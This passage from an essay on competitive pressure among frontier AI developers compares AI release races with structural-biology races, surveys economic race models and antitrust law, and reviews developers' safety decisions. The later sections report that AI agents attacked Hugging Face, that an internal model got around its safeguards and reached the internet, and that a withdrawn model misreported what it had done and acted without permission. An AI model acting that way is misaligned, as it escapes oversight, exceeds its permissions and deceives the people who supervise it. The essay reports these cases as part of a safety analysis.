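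Money from investors lasts too. In June 2026 Anthropic still had most of the $141.1 billion it had raised. A rival with a better model can make it harder for Anthropic to raise more, but can't take away what it already has. Computing contracts are similar. They leave Anthropic with fixed bills but also reserve chips that a rival may be unable to get, because suppliers need years to build new data centres.

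Control over distribution helps some companies more than others. Google can put a model in front of people who already use its search engine and phones, even if a competitor's model is slightly better. Anthropic depends more on others to reach customers. According to ITPro, 48 percent of its revenue between January and September 2026 came through its cloud partners, Amazon and Google. Both partners also offer competing models, so a customer who buys Claude through Amazon can switch to a different model without finding a new supplier.

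Customers also generate data that a company can use to improve its models, but collecting that data can drive customers away. Zvi lists the data-retention rules for Fable, another of Anthropic's models, among the company's problems in the third quarter. Businesses with confidential documents may prefer a slightly worse model from a company that keeps less of what they send.

These advantages work like reputation in science. A well-known laboratory can lose a race to an unknown one and still get most of the citations. An established AI company can likewise release second and still sell through its existing contracts, partners and customer habits. A late release therefore hurts large companies less, but an early lead is more valuable to a new company that has yet to build these advantages.

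### When a lead helps build the next model

The strongest reason to think the runner-up could lose everything is that a lead in research may compound. A company can use its best model to help build the next one. A better model helps more, so its successor arrives sooner and helps even more with the model after that. If this argument is right, a company a few months ahead today could be out of reach in a few years.

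Help from AI doesn't by itself widen the leader's lead. If the runner-up reaches the leader's present capability three months later, it gets the same help three months later and stays three months behind. A three-month lead matters more only if progress speeds up, because more then happens in three months.

Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build and the leader is three months, or half a generation, ahead. If each generation takes 10 percent less time than the one before, after ten generations a new one takes about two months, and a three-month lead equals almost one and a half generations. But if the runner-up learns from the leader's products and closes a tenth of the time gap with each generation, the lead shrinks to about one month, which is still half a generation. The leader gets further ahead in capability only if research speeds up faster than rivals catch up.

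Rivals have been catching up quickly, so freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. The frequent changes of leader also suggest that leads did not compound much before June 2026, since a compounding lead should have kept the same company in front for longer and longer. But Epoch AI can rank only the models it can test, so a company could be further ahead with a model it uses internally. The evidence is also mostly from before AI models were doing much of the research.

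By Anthropic's own index of automation, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The increase is still large enough to make the argument for compounding more plausible than it was a year earlier.

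Leading a quarter of the work doesn't make research much faster. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74 percent as long, or go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, which is consistent with this arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues examined the same feedback in September 2026 and found it "not currently strong enough".

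Anthropic's prospectus gives the possibility more attention, warning that models able to improve their successors could pass on flaws that people would struggle to detect, and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. CBS News notes that AI does not yet have this ability. A prospectus is written to attract investors and to warn them about everything that might go wrong, so it can't settle whether compounding has begun, though it is better evidence of what the company is planning for.

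Compounding can make a manager hurry even if the manager thinks it is unlikely. Anthropic tells investors that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of value in 2025, Cabot Wealth reports, so the prize for a lasting lead could be enormous. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 5 percent chance that this year's leader will stay ahead for good and gain $2 trillion. If a month's delay would lower the company's chance of being that leader by 10 percentage points, the delay has an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.1 × $2 trillion, or $10 billion. That is four times the revenue of about $2.5 billion a month that Anthropic lost in the earlier example of a model that came out three months late.

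These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 5 percent chance. A manager who thought the chance was 0.5 percent would count only $1 billion. Managers have never seen a compounding lead, so they can't check their estimates against experience. Structural biologists overestimated their losses even though there had been more than a thousand races in their field.

A compounding lead would put the company under more pressure to rush its checks before internal deployment, and the pressure would be greatest when faster research left the least time for them. The company would have less reason to hurry the public release, which might even help rivals by letting them study the model.

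### Losing once and losing repeatedly

A priority race happens once for each result, while the next release race begins within weeks. Each release race matters less if losing it doesn't hurt a company's chances in the next. If a lead lasts seven weeks and a company has several chances a year to take it, losing one race costs the company a fraction of the extra revenue it could earn from leading that year. It can finish its tests and aim to win the next race.

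The stakes rise when part of the loss carries over. Suppose that losing one race costs a company 1 unit, and that a fraction k of each race's loss carries over into the next. Over n races, the total loss is

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹

The table shows the total over ten races, which would take about sixteen months at the pace of Epoch AI's index.

| Share carried over (k) | Total loss over ten races | Example of what would cause it |
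|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Customers return as soon as the company has a better model |
| 0.5 | 2 | Some customers have signed long contracts with the rival |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | The rival has secured most of the scarce capital and chips |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | The rival's lead grows with every new model |

If k is below 1, the loss fades and the total approaches 1 / (1 − k) however long the race continues. If k is above 1, the loss grows with each race, and losing early is worse than losing late. The sales evidence suggests that k is fairly low, and the lasting advantages suggest that it is higher, but the available figures don't give an exact value. A company's decisions depend on what its managers believe k is.

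Each protein has only one first structure, but a biologist races to solve many proteins during her career, and losing one race also somewhat reduces the attention her later papers get. This effect was twice as large for novices as for experienced scientists. A young researcher therefore has more at stake in her first race than what she would lose on that paper.

Hill and Stein contrast early models of patent races, in which the contest ends when one firm wins, with later models of races that have several stages or never end. Depending on the assumptions, a firm that falls behind may continue at the same speed, work harder to overtake the leader, or drop out. In a 1983 paper on patent races, Drew Fudenberg and his co-authors showed that a follower with no chance of overtaking may give up even when it is only slightly behind, which allows the leader to relax. When overtaking is possible, both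 firms have a reason to keep going. The frequent changes of leader in AI suggest that overtaking is easy, so the companies are likely to go on racing even though each loss is small.

Repeated races can also help companies keep agreements to hold back. Suppose two companies have agreed to run full safety tests. One could gain 6 units by cutting its tests short before the next release, but its rival would then do the same from that point on, leaving each company 2 units worse off in every later race. Breaking the agreement would benefit the company only if fewer than three later races followed. At one race every seven weeks, three races take about five months, so companies that expected to compete for years would have good reason to keep the agreement.

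The agreement works only if each company can see whether the other is running its tests, which is difficult when both keep their methods secret. It also fails if either company expects to gain a lead so large that the rival can never retaliate. A belief that leads compound therefore raises the value of winning the next race and weakens the threat of retaliation that might otherwise have kept the companies careful.

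Even when losing one race matters little, frequent races give a company many occasions to take a shortcut. A shortcut that adds a 1 percent chance of a serious accident may look acceptable for one release, but if the company takes it for seven releases, the chance of at least one accident is nearly 7 percent. A scientist who has finished one structure can take her time on the next if nobody else is working on it, but a frontier developer usually has to respond to a rival's release before it has finished learning from its own.

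## Does the number of competitors change the pressure?

A frontier developer has to respond to rivals' releases so often partly because it has several rivals. It is less clear whether having more rivals makes a developer more willing to take shortcuts. Extra competitors increase the danger in some economic models and reduce it in others.

### Two teams to a protein

Thousands of structural biologists compete for jobs and grants, but few work on the same protein at the same time. Nearly all the races that Hill and Stein found in the Protein Data Bank were between two teams, and about 95 percent of projects had no recorded rival. The data bank doesn't include teams that gave up before depositing a structure, so races are somewhat more common and more crowded than its records show.

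Entering such a race is cheap. Hill and Stein estimate that a structure costs $80,000 to $160,000, and public X-ray facilities are usually free for academic teams that publish their results. A laboratory with trained staff can start work on a new protein without telling anyone. A biologist therefore has many potential rivals, and although usually none of them is working on the same protein, the biologist can't reliably know this. Because biologists greatly overestimate their chance of losing a race, much of the pressure on them comes from imagined rivals.

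### Five companies at the frontier

AI has fewer competitors in total than science, but more in each race. The Indian broadcaster NDTV names five frontier developers in the United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. It also cites a count by the newspaper Nikkei of 16 models released in September 2026 by ten leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi. The American companies released or updated at least ten to twelve models that month. Together that is nearly one release a day, though some were only variants of existing models.

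Reaching the frontier is expensive. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026, enough to pay for about 37,000 protein structures at Hill and Stein's higher cost estimate. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci argue in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that as these costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers.

Following the frontier costs much less than advancing it. A company can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, and American developers accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models. Many followers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and modify the model. A newcomer can build on one of these open-weight models instead of starting from scratch.

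The number of competitors depends on what developers are competing for. A developer selling routine work to price-conscious customers has fifteen or more rivals. One trying to build the most capable model has perhaps four, and they are easy to identify because nobody can hide a data centre that uses as much power as a city. Developers therefore know more than scientists do about who their competitors are. They may not know how far those competitors have got, because they can test a rival's model on the day it comes out but can't test models the rival uses only internally.

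### When only the winner can cause a disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave an early argument that more teams make an AI race more dangerous. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of precaution q between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution builds the AI, which is safe with probability equal to the winner's q and otherwise causes a disaster.

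A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. With e at 0, the teams don't care who wins, and with e at 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A small cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut can cause a disaster only if the team wins, and it wins one time in n. Adding teams therefore leaves the benefit of a shortcut unchanged while lowering its expected cost. The teams settle on

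q = μ / (e × n)

or on full precautions if this comes to more than 1. If μ is 1 and e is 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose q = 0.4 and have a 60 percent chance of disaster.

In the shortcut rule, extra teams reduce p, the probability of harm that a team's own shortcut adds. Each team can tell itself that its carelessness probably won't matter because another team will probably win.

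### Knowing how far rivals have got

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowledge can be dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas, with enmity set at 0.5. In the columns where μ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. Where μ is 5, it gains only a fifth of that gap, so skill matters more than skipping precautions.

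| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. If skill matters most in deciding the winner, the winner of a five-team race is rarely weak, so extra teams slightly reduce the danger. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind, which is more likely with five teams than with two.

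A biologist knows roughly how good her own laboratory is but not who is competing with her, so her position most resembles the middle row. AI developers can see more of their rivals, which puts them nearer the bottom row. This makes five AI developers far more dangerous than five equally capable teams that can't see one another if skill matters more than haste, but slightly safer if haste matters more.

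Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in a preliminary draft titled *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object that this result depends on an extreme assumption. In the earlier model, the team that is ahead wins for certain, however small its lead. The draft's model adds luck, so a small lead only improves a team's chances. In its two-player version, players compete harder if they learn that they are close and relax if they learn that they are far apart. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive (very high contest sensitivity).

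Ordinary model releases don't seem to be that decisive, since Anthropic kept growing after OpenAI gained ground on it, but a race to AGI might be. Seeing rivals' progress could therefore calm companies while they compete for this year's customers, but alarm them if they came to believe that the next model would decide the race.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors in a different way. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources, such as computing and staff, between speed and safety. Speed improves the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together devote more to speed and less to safety. AGI then arrives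 sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 to start a competitor, they divided an existing pool by taking with them some of the few people who knew how to build large models. Chinese developers mostly brought their own engineers and money, so they enlarged the pool as well as dividing it. Dziuda expects entry to add to the danger too, and told the University of Chicago that the race gets riskier "as the firms try to outpace one another". Gan also finds that extra labs make each lab race harder, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given research effort doesn't depend on the number of labs.

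The model has a critical number of firms. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI, and above it, a firm can expect to lose but races anyway. The condition that separates the two cases is that the expected payoff from achieving AGI equals zero. In a simplified version, a firm gains V from a safe AGI and loses D in a catastrophe, which happens with probability d. The payoff is zero when

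(1 − d)V = dD

which means that d = V / (V + D). The number of firms affects the outcome through d, because more firms spend less on safety.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe AGI is worth 100 to a firm and a catastrophe costs it 300, so the expected payoff is zero when the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent. If that chance is 10 percent with two firms and rises by 5 points with each additional firm, the critical number is five. With four firms, achieving AGI has an expected value of 80 − 60 = 20. With six, it is 70 − 90 = −20, even if the sixth firm is careful and well run. The firms keep racing because dropping out would not protect them, as in Tan's "suicide region."

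Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on how many firms there are. Below the critical number, extra computing can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, while above it, extra computing makes AGI more dangerous. A government that restricts chips without knowing which side of that number the industry is on could therefore increase the risk. Nobody has measured the critical number for the real industry, and companies that expect an enormous prize would put it much higher than companies that fear a catastrophe.

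### When the most reckless competitor sets the risk

Polborn (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finding that two is the most dangerous number of competitors. In the paper's model, each competitor decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond an unknown threshold it destroys everyone. The least restrained competitor determines whether that happens, whoever wins.

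A competitor that is more careful than the others faces the same risk as they do but is less likely to win. All the competitors therefore end up equally reckless, at a level set by whichever of them values winning most.

Extra competitors reduce recklessness here because they make a small advantage less valuable. Loosening the restrictions slightly could well decide who wins against one rival, but probably won't against nine. The main danger stays the same, since a catastrophe kills a competitor regardless of how many others die too. This result holds only if no competitor values the prize more than avoiding the catastrophe.

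In one of Polborn's examples, the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and a small advantage is very likely to decide the contest. His formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two competitors, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. A single developer would take no risk because it would have nobody to beat.

These figures assume that newcomers value winning no more than the original two do, which may not be true. By the same formula, adding a third competitor like the others lowers the chance of catastrophe from 42 to 39 percent. But if the third values winning twice as much, the chance rises to 56 percent, because the others match its recklessness. Each company that enters a race makes it more likely that at least one cares unusually little about the danger.

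Polborn's result is the reverse of Armstrong's because the two models differ in whose mistakes can cause a disaster. If only the winner's can, each extra team makes a racer's own carelessness seem less important, but if anyone's can, that carelessness is just as dangerous however many teams compete. The break-ins of 2026 fit the second assumption better, since the AI models that did the damage were still in testing and had not won the race. But those harms were limited, while both Polborn and Armstrong model a disaster that strikes every competitor.

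### Waiting for a rival to make the mistake

A rival's early release can also be a reason to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci study two firms that can each release an AI model now, or test it now and release it later. A firm that releases an unsafe model pays for part of the harm and withdraws the model. After any release, everyone knows whether that model was safe. If both models turn out to be safe, the firm that released first keeps more than half the market.

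The table shows each firm's expected profit over both periods, calculated from their equations with invented numbers. Each model has a 40 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe model with no competitor earns 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs its owner 2. An early release therefore loses money at first, with an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. Testing finds every danger, and the two models' risks are moderately correlated because the firms use similar methods.

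| Market share the first firm keeps | Both wait | Goes first alone | Waits while rival goes first | Both go first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.26 | Both wait |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.26 | Either both wait or both go first |
| 95% | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.26 | Both go first |

Both firms would always do best by waiting together. When going first secures 95 percent of the market, each prefers to release early whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 0.26 instead of the 0.36 they would get by waiting. When going first secures 80 percent, each prefers to do whatever its rival does. Choi and colleagues call this second outcome a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out (FOMO).

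Because testing is never perfect in practice, firms have more to learn from a rival's release. Suppose that going first secures only 60 percent of the market, that tests find 60 percent of dangers, and that the two models are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe. One firm then releases early and earns 0.16, while the other waits to see what happens and earns 0.24. If the danger were somewhat greater, both firms might prefer to wait, even when they would earn more in total if one went first.

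Similarity between AI models can either reduce or increase the pressure to race. It lets a cautious firm learn more from a rival's accident, which gives it a reason to wait. But if one model is safe, the other probably is too, so the firms are more likely to compete in the market later, which makes an early start more valuable.

Scientists can also learn by waiting, and scooped teams often use the winner's structure to finish their own. But a biologist who waits on purpose gives up most of her chance of being first, and she can't learn from her rival's paper whether her own crystals are any good. An AI company that comes second can still sell to the same customers a month later, after seeing which of the leader's safeguards failed.

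The model assumes that a firm can withdraw a dangerous product before it does further harm. A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Other open-weight developers could learn from one firm's mistake, but the harm from it could continue.

### Why a count isn't enough

Under these models, we can't infer from the smaller number of AI developers that they are under either less pressure than scientists or more. Going from two competitors to five raises the danger if only the winner can cause a disaster and everyone knows how capable the others are, but lowers it if any competitor can cause one and all are equally keen to win. Two firms may race or wait, depending on how much the first to release gets to keep.

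The simple argument also counts people who aren't competing. A biologist may have thousands of colleagues, but they put pressure on her only if they might be working on her protein, and usually none are. A frontier developer can be certain that at least four well-funded companies are working on the same thing. In Hill and Stein's model of haste, the chance of having a rival would be low for the biologist and 100 percent for the developer. A biologist who knew she had a rival would probably feel much of the same urgency, but AI developers feel it with every model.

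### Can five companies agree to slow down?

Having few competitors could still help in another way, because a few companies can reach an agreement more easily than a whole profession can. They know whom to invite, and each can see when the others release a model. A smaller group is also more likely to keep the agreement. If each member independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 77 percent for a group of five and 46 percent for a group of fifteen.

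Scientists can agree to hold back even in a large profession, because they need agreement only from the people working on the same problem. About forty flu researchers were enough for the 2012 pause in bird-flu research. Structural biologists used to leave a protein to the team that had grown its crystals, but the custom ended when the field grew too large. Similarly, an agreement among five AI companies may not last if the number of frontier developers grows.

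The kind of agreement firms need depends on how much of the market a firm would keep by going first. In the two-firm table, firms that would keep 80 percent need only reassurance, because each is happy to wait if it believes the other will. Firms that would keep 95 percent need enforcement, because each would gain by breaking its promise. One company may be able to start slowing down without an agreement. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more slowly gives its competitors a reason to slow down too. But such a commitment is hard to make convincing when a company can change its own policy at any time.

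Gan summarises a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms approach a rising safety threshold, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. A company could keep a promise to delay its releases while racing ahead with internal deployment, and its rivals could not easily tell.

An agreement among the five American companies would also leave out the ten Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which roughly limits how long the leaders could pause and stay ahead. A two-week delay for testing would use up little of that lead, while a six-month pause could erase it. However, the followers might also slow down, since companies that learn from the leaders' models would have nothing new to copy.

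### Agreements that competition law forbids

American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, whatever their benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. The penalties can include prison, and customers who sue can recover three times what they lost. Two companies that agree to slow down together might break this law, though a company that slows down alone doesn't.

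The lawyer Nicholas Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of breaking the law discourages useful cooperation even when the cooperation would be legal. Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on what AI companies may do together. The possible forms of cooperation Felstead lists include testing one another's models, sharing reports of accidents and near misses, sharing computing power for safety research, setting technical standards, and pausing development when a model crosses an agreed danger threshold.

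The legal risk varies widely across that list. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without having to give up any sales. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an arrangement for its members to share safety information. Felstead lists those members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing becomes riskier when it reveals prices, costs or release dates, because competitors can use those to coordinate their sales. A joint pause is the riskiest because it directly limits what the companies produce, so a court might treat it as an output restriction whatever its purpose.

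Good intentions may not be a legal defence for AI companies that agree to a joint pause. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society that had forbidden engineers to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would have to explain why their argument was different, perhaps by saying that they were setting a safety standard, which courts often allow, and not suppressing competition.

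Felstead proposes that Congress or the regulators accommodate safety work in antitrust law. Congress did something similar with a law on joint research, which it extended to joint production in 1993. Under that law, companies that notify the government of a venture generally face only actual damages instead of triple damages. This would be a reasonable model for shared testing but less useful for a pause, because agreeing not to release a product is not research. The European Union exempts some research agreements, but for competitors the exemption generally applies only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, which the leading AI companies could easily exceed.

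### The cartel objection

Skeptics of these proposals can point out that a group of dominant companies agreeing to release fewer products is a cartel under competition law. Customers would wait longer for better models and pay more for the old ones. The companies could set safety standards that they already met and newcomers could not afford. They would also decide what counted as dangerous.

Cooperation on a public benefit can go wrong, as it did among carmakers. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. In 2021 the European Commission found that they had used the meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning it more thoroughly than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. Their cars would probably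 have polluted less if the companies had competed.

Choi and colleagues' model makes the objection more precise. Two firms that coordinate perfectly no longer race each other, but they choose the release date that maximises their joint profit. That date is best for society only if they pay the right share of any harm. Suppose that a safe AI model gives consumers 3 units of benefit for every unit of profit, and that an unsafe one does 20 units of harm. The firms should then be liable for 20 / (1 + 3) = 5 units. If they expect to pay only 2, they will accept too much risk even while cooperating, and if they expect to pay 10, they will be too cautious and withhold a useful product.

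A cartel would therefore be a poor way to set the pace of AI, though it might still be safer than an unrestrained race. Narrow agreements avoid much of the problem, because companies can share accident reports and test results without discussing release dates. If they agree to a pause, they could publish its terms, have an independent body decide when it starts and ends, and let any newcomer join on the same terms.

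They can also seek a slower race without a private agreement, by lobbying the government together. American competition law generally allows rivals to do this, even for rules that would restrict their own industry. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this may be one reason AI companies call for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to keep up. A government could still write the rule to suit the companies that asked for it, but it would have to do so in public, where voters and newcomers could object.

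## How have AI developers behaved under competitive pressure?

Since 2025, outsiders have learned a good deal about how long AI developers test their models and how they decide when to release them. Some developers hurried because of a rival, and some stopped work that their rivals were free to continue. A company's reasons for a decision are usually harder to establish than the decision itself. A company's admission that competition influenced it is strong evidence, because admitting this doesn't help its reputation. Accounts from unnamed employees are weaker evidence, and a decision that merely follows a rival's release could have had another cause.

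### Days of testing instead of months

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its latest models. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. Testers had been given six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper linked the shorter testing times to pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive.

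OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, one of the outside testers, wrote in its report on o3 that it had tested the model in a relatively short time.

Testing time is a poor measure of how careful a developer is. In Hill and Stein's survey, biologists who expected a rival planned to spend a third less time on a project but to drop very few checks, and automated tests could also cover in hours what once took people weeks. But automated tests are likely to miss dangers that skilled testers need two months to notice, because people can only write tests for dangers they already know about. The newspaper's account is therefore good evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests and fair evidence that the tests became less thorough. The only evidence that competition was the cause comes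 from unnamed insiders.

OpenAI gave a clearer sign of its rivals' influence the same month, when it revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The new version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The rule shows that OpenAI expected a rival's carelessness to affect its own standards, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI has ever used the rule.

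### A "code red" at OpenAI

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's models on many tests. About two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Information*. He told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising and assistants for shopping and health. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model, while OpenAI said it had been working on it for months.

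The memo leaves little doubt that a competitor made OpenAI hurry, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took shortcuts on safety. The company postponed new products, not safety tests. The employees who asked for more time reportedly wanted to improve the model, which might or might not have made it safer. Altman told CNBC on the day of the release that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared. OpenAI seems to have overestimated the damage on this occasion, just as structural biologists overestimate how much they lose by coming second.

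### A model without safety results

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2025. Its technical report compares the model with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on reasoning and coding, but gives no results from tests for dangerous capabilities.

DeepSeek may have run such tests without publishing them. Even if it ran none, competition was not necessarily the reason. A small company may lack the staff, believe its model is too weak to be dangerous, or do only what its government requires. People who cite V3.2 as a result of racing are inferring the cause from the lack of published test results.

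DeepSeek disclosed more about an earlier model, R1, when it wanted scientific credit. Before *Nature* published a paper on R1 in September 2025, the researchers responded to the journal's reviewers by adding information about the model's safety, which DeepSeek's customers had not insisted on.

### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models by level of danger, with stricter safeguards at each level, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic still had not defined level 4 in the promised detail, which included tests to give early warning that a model was approaching that level.

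Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024, and that its current policy did describe the capabilities that would put a model in level 4. By this account, the change came months before the release, so a last-minute rush is an unlikely explanation. Obsolete offers no evidence that a rival prompted the change.

Anthropic made a larger change to its safety policy in February 2026 and explicitly cited competition as a reason. It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Because the company gave the reason itself, this change is the clearest evidence that competition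 has weakened a developer's safety policy.

The reasoning resembles Tan's argument that holding back achieves little if a close rival will go ahead anyway. But a company can weaken a promise without taking shortcuts. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise when doing so became difficult, and later in 2026 it delayed work that its new policy apparently allowed.

### Pauses at OpenAI

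In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took a two-week pause from some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for completing tasks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the pause covered models OpenAI intended to deploy, and the company used the time to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring of them. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

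After an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the decision had come "at a real competitive cost". They gave no figure, and companies have an interest in publicizing their sacrifices. But the two also complained that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

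On 28 September OpenAI also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

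Altman's explanation makes the decision look less like a sacrifice. A model that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to sell it. The company had released the predecessor less than a month earlier and hoped to train the same underlying model further. OpenAI's own tests did stop a release, but the company didn't have to choose between safety and a model that customers would have liked.

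### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training and testing in August, after break-ins by its own models. The following month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a fanatically devoted group. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

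Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the same access its employees have. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek a similar understanding with China. Anthropic immediately committed only to giving evaluators access, which took little time.

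Altman agreed with the general aim, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. If he meant this, OpenAI should not need the rule that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival goes without them.

On 30 November Anthropic went further and postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called this "very substantial in a race" in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median leader in Epoch AI's index stays in front, which supports his description. He also said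 Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

Anthropic has not stopped all its research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments are continuing, which will win back some of the lost time. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that, before the delay, the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would achieve about as much in the other 46 weeks as in 92 weeks at the old pace.

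Anthropic is using the time partly to protect its models from theft and partly to work on alignment, which means making models behave according to human values and intentions. It has moved dozens of employees to this work, monitoring and other safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Together they make up roughly 3 percent of its staff.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The wait applies to internal deployment, where developers may be most tempted to rush. It slows research only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 10 percent faster, for example, they would lose about a day and a half of progress. The loss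 is greater when a new model is a bigger improvement on the last, which is also when the wait is most useful.

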